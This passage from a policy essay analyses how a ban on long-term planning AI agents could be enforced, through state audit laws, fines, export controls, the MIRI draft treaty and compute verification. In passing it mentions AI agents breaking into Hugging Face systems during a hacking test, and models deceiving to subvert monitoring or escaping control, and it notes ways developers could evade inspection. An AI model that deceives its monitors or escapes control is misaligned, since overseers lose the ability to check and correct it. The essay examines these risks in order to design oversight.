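| Illinois audits, from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework and the related rules | No |
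| California's register of auditors, due by 2029 | State officials | The auditors' registration and conduct | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company staff, outside evaluators and a board committee | Whether the company's controls work | Only if the company agrees |
| Companies' own pauses, 2026 | The company | Whatever it considers unsafe | Yes, for as long as it likes |

Illinois has the strongest of these laws. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also requires independent audits, which the otherwise similar laws in California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result.

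But the auditor judges the developer mainly against a framework that the developer wrote. If the framework allowed reinforcement learning on month-long tasks, the imagined firm could train its planner and pass the audit. Illinois requires the framework to address catastrophic risks, including a model's escape from its developer's control, but lets the developer define the thresholds and choose the safeguards.

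The reporting rules might also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Under the engrossed text, developers must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model's use of deception to subvert their controls or monitoring if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The break-in injured nobody and began in a hacking test, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report the break-in within the law's 72-hour deadline. A regulator enforcing a ban would want to know about such incidents, so it would need a lower reporting threshold.

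California's new laws regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed one bill on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law and another creating a register of auditors, CIO Dive reports. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. The legislature weakened one safeguard. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final summary only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon after approving its work.

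The White House accord covers more of the development process but is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six technology companies signed it with President Trump. They agreed to monitor models during training and after release, and to prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team and an outside evaluator would check these controls, and a board committee would make sure the company fixed any problems. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an evaluator with different standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may conduct them.

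A June 2026 order also set up a voluntary arrangement for federal officials to examine advanced models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Such a review comes too late to stop anyone from building a planner. A draft federal bill described by DLA Piper would go further than the accord by having the government license the organisations that audit large developers.

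OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's pauses included its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, the kind of work that a ban on long-term planning agents would regulate. These pauses are evidence that a developer can interrupt expensive training without collapsing, which makes a legal stop order more realistic. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when the danger has passed, and its competitors don't have to pause.

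A better system could build on these measures. Auditors who learn to read training code for an Illinois audit could later inspect it for a federal regulator. The country would still need a rule that specifies which training is forbidden, and an official with the power to stop such training.

### Fines, prison and detection

Suppose a forbidden planner would earn a company *G* dollars, the regulator has a probability *q* of catching the company, and the fine is *F*. If the company cares only about money and can keep the planner's earnings after paying, the fine deters it when

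*F > G/q*.

With *G* at $500 million and *q* at 50%, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. If the regulator also confiscates the planner before it earns anything, the condition becomes

*F > G(1 − q)/q*,

and a fine above $500 million is enough. At a 90% chance of detection, confiscation brings the figure down to about $56 million. Better inspection can therefore do as much as a much larger fine.

Illinois's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law classes as large. A fine that size might persuade a company to file a report on time, but it would not deter one from training a planner worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine set as a share of revenue would be more effective, though a start-up with little revenue could still treat it as an acceptable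 risk.

The penalty also has to apply to the unlawful training run itself, because a developer that thought a catastrophe unlikely would ignore a penalty that applied only after one.

An advantage of prison over fines is that the company cannot take the punishment for the executive. The Sanders-Casar bill, for example, includes sentences of up to 20 years. The threat of prison should deter managers of large laboratories fairly well, because they are few and easy to identify, and they have a lot to lose. It would be less likely to deter someone who believes that the planner is safe, or that it will make its owner too powerful to prosecute.

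Severe sentences would give developers another reason not to test their models for forbidden abilities. The law could protect people who report promptly and reserve prison for those who lie in a filing, hide a training run or defy a stop order. These offences are also easier to prove than a system's dangerous capability, because a prosecutor can point to a document or a running machine.

### Small developers and universities

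A high compute threshold exempts most small firms from training restrictions, but controls on production resources would apply to them whenever they retrain a large model. A company with ten employees could not easily file a detailed plan each time it adjusted a customer-service assistant. The regulator could approve common kinds of retraining in advance, such as imitation of written examples or reinforcement learning with episodes shorter than an hour, and require plans only for other kinds.

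A ban should still apply to developers of every size, with lower fees and simpler forms for small ones. The main duties in Illinois do not apply to a developer with revenue of $500 million or less, even if its model exceeds the compute threshold. That exemption makes sense for paperwork, but a new laboratory with rich investors and no sales could build a planner as dangerous as any other.

Few universities can afford to train a model near the ban's threshold, but many want to study one. Illinois does not treat access given mainly for research or evaluation as deployment, so a developer can share a model with academics without triggering the reports required at release. Under a ban, academics could work with registered models in secure facilities, in line with Cohen's preference for contained study. They would no longer be free to copy a model to their own computers or publish every detail.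 Researchers whose results might embarrass the developer would need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

The ban would allow small experiments, including most tests of agents that do not resist being switched off. But researchers could not experiment on the banned systems while developing the theory needed to lift the ban.

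## Enforcing a ban across borders

A national ban on dangerously capable long-term planning agents applies only to people and machines within one government's reach. A company barred from training such an agent at home might rent chips abroad or work through a foreign subsidiary, and its foreign competitors could keep developing their own. The country with the ban would still be in danger, because an agent that escaped human control elsewhere could attack computers anywhere.

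Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers don't know how far beyond today's best models the danger lies, so these delays may or may not matter.

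A government that wants a longer delay can deny other countries the hardware, or agree on common rules with them and verify that everyone complies.

### Denying others the hardware

Export controls are practical because so few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of a machine needed to make them. A government with influence over these firms can slow almost any country's AI industry.

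The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries, so on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted that too. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the US, according to a news aggregator's summary, HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

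Export controls have drawbacks for enforcing a ban. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to develop their own, although he thought they were many years behind. If they succeed, the US will lose its leverage, and inspectors under any later treaty will have a second supply chain to track. The controls also limit China's computing power whether or not a Chinese firm is training a planner. They leave American firms free to train one, so China gets no assurance in return for the chips it loses.

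### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would make chip controls part of a treaty led by the US and China. The treaty would forbid artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is close to the idea of a dangerously capable LTPA, but inspectors would not have to recognise such a system. They would enforce limits on training compute:

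- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.
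- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The 10²⁴ limit is about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and because algorithms keep improving.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. At the declared sites, they would install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. They could also require network connections fast enough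 to run a model but too slow to train one with the methods of 2025. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also bans some research, including work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training across many small sites, and on designing better AI chips. Otherwise, the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling until consumer computers were enough for dangerous AI. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. This may be feasible, since the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. It is less clear whether the US Constitution allows such restrictions. A 1946 law makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the Supreme Court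 has never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment.

If a country openly broke the rules, treaty members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Chips would be gathered at known sites partly so that other countries could disable them more easily. Members would also normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

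Scher and colleagues concede that the world would give up some beneficial AI and the US would give up its lead. Verification might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. The researchers also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### A cap with an exception for one laboratory

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which Miotti and Akash Wasil first published in 2023, before Britain's AI Safety Summit, proposes a similar cap. Only a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would be allowed to train systems using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between that limit and a lower one, which the paper does not specify, developers would need to convince a regulator that their systems were safe. Smaller training runs would be unaffected.

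The laboratory would let researchers study systems that everyone else is forbidden to build, which might help them develop the theory needed to lift the ban. Without competitors, it could work more slowly than a company, but it would face the same testing dilemma.

Miotti would require positive evidence of safety for systems in the regulated band, but he admits that AI experts do not know how to provide it, so a strict regulator would approve almost nothing. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would have an easier job because they would mainly check that a training run was small enough and used familiar methods.

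Miotti wanted one major country to adopt a cap first and most of the leading AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but no such treaty followed. He proposed using export controls and sanctions to pressure the other countries.

### What inspectors can see

Arms-control treaties have sometimes left out activities that their members could not detect. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests for this reason. A later treaty covers those tests, and Tim Fist, a technology-policy researcher, told the Center for Humane Technology that a network of about 300 monitoring stations made this possible. The stations can detect an underground explosion from far away, but a distant observer would have no comparable way to find out what a model is learning.

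Even an inspector inside the data centre could not easily tell. If *N* chips each perform at most *s* operations a second for *t* seconds, the training compute cannot exceed

*C = N × s × t*.

In one day of training, 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second use at most 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. Suppose the firm that wanted to train a model on simulated companies does two such runs, one with episodes of one simulated day and the other with episodes of 30 simulated days. Both runs might use almost the same chips, electricity and network traffic, but only the second trains a long-term planner.

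A treaty aimed only at planners would therefore have to inspect everything a domestic regulator would, including the base model, the reward, the length of each episode and any scaffold that searches among a finished model's plans. A domestic regulator can demand this information under threat of prosecution, but a foreign inspector would be asking a rival state to reveal some of its most valuable methods, perhaps including military simulations. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, nonetheless finds that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme combines special hardware in each data centre with a separate facility, checked by both sides, where computers can analyse data without revealing it. Such a facility might be able to check the length of an episode without showing anyone the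 code. But a developer could disguise a long episode as several short ones that pass rewards forward, and the checking program would have to detect this.

Limits on large-scale training avoid most of these difficulties. Scher and colleagues would rather base the limits on what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute, as in the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

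A general limit also makes it harder to abandon the treaty suddenly. If the treaty allowed imitation learners of any size, a country could lawfully train an enormous one, withdraw, and retrain it as a planner within weeks. But a general limit also forbids large imitation learners that Cohen would allow, and it might miss small planners. The MIRI draft could cover some of these planners by excluding reinforcement learning with long episodes from its list of approved techniques. Inspectors would need no additional access, because they would already read the code for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

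The draft is weaker on inference. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new system than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought existing systems could not contribute much to building superintelligence. Since Claude now leads some of Anthropic's research, a treaty signed today would probably need stricter checks on how people use existing models.

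### Secret projects

Some clusters large enough to break the treaty may be small enough to hide. The table below shows what Scher and colleagues say about finding clusters and how long each cluster would need to reach the limits, assuming every chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| H100 chips | Could inspectors find the cluster? | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
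| 16 | The owner need not declare it | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | Perhaps with difficulty | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 3 hours | 28 hours |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than two weeks, but it would need more than three years to train a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft is therefore much better at preventing secret training of new frontier models than secret retraining of old ones. This is a serious weakness for a ban on planners, because retraining an existing model may be enough to produce one.

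Scher and colleagues would also rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They think large secret facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but governments might build them later, which is a reason to act early. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is more optimistic about detection. He summarises his plan for the US and China in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, where he estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. But the number of hidden chips matters more than their share. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s, the other 1% would be equivalent to 100,000, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours.

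### Rivalry and concentrated power

A government might also refuse to sign because it wants to win the race. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to stop. This argument would probably persuade a leader who believed the 10% figure and trusted the inspections, but one who thought the chance was one in ten thousand might still prefer to race.

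Kokotajlo would reduce what a country could gain by breaking the agreement. He wants companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability, so that no project has an overwhelming lead. Each side could also destroy computing capacity that the other had built since the deal, either with a remote switch or by attacking data centres in third countries. The US might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a world war. Both governments would have to accept being this vulnerable, which seems at least as hard to negotiate as a limit on training.

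Critics also worry that the MIRI draft would give governments too much power. It would put AI infrastructure under central supervision and let officials track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if somebody would otherwise build superintelligence fairly soon. It also does little to reassure countries other than the United States and China. An Indian university, for example, would need approval from both for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which a $500,000 cluster could reach in about a week.

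### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI but have not agreed to limit its development. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which schedule the next exchange for in or before November.

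Before President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

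The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop either country from building a dangerous planner.

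The dispute over chips makes a stricter agreement harder to reach. China threatened countermeasures against the November export rule, and the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out the MIRI draft for now.

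Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their agreement all at once, and would start with measures that build trust and transparency. The incident channel could be one. A more useful next step for enforcement would be to exchange lists of large data centres, since inspectors need to know where chips are before they can monitor them. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
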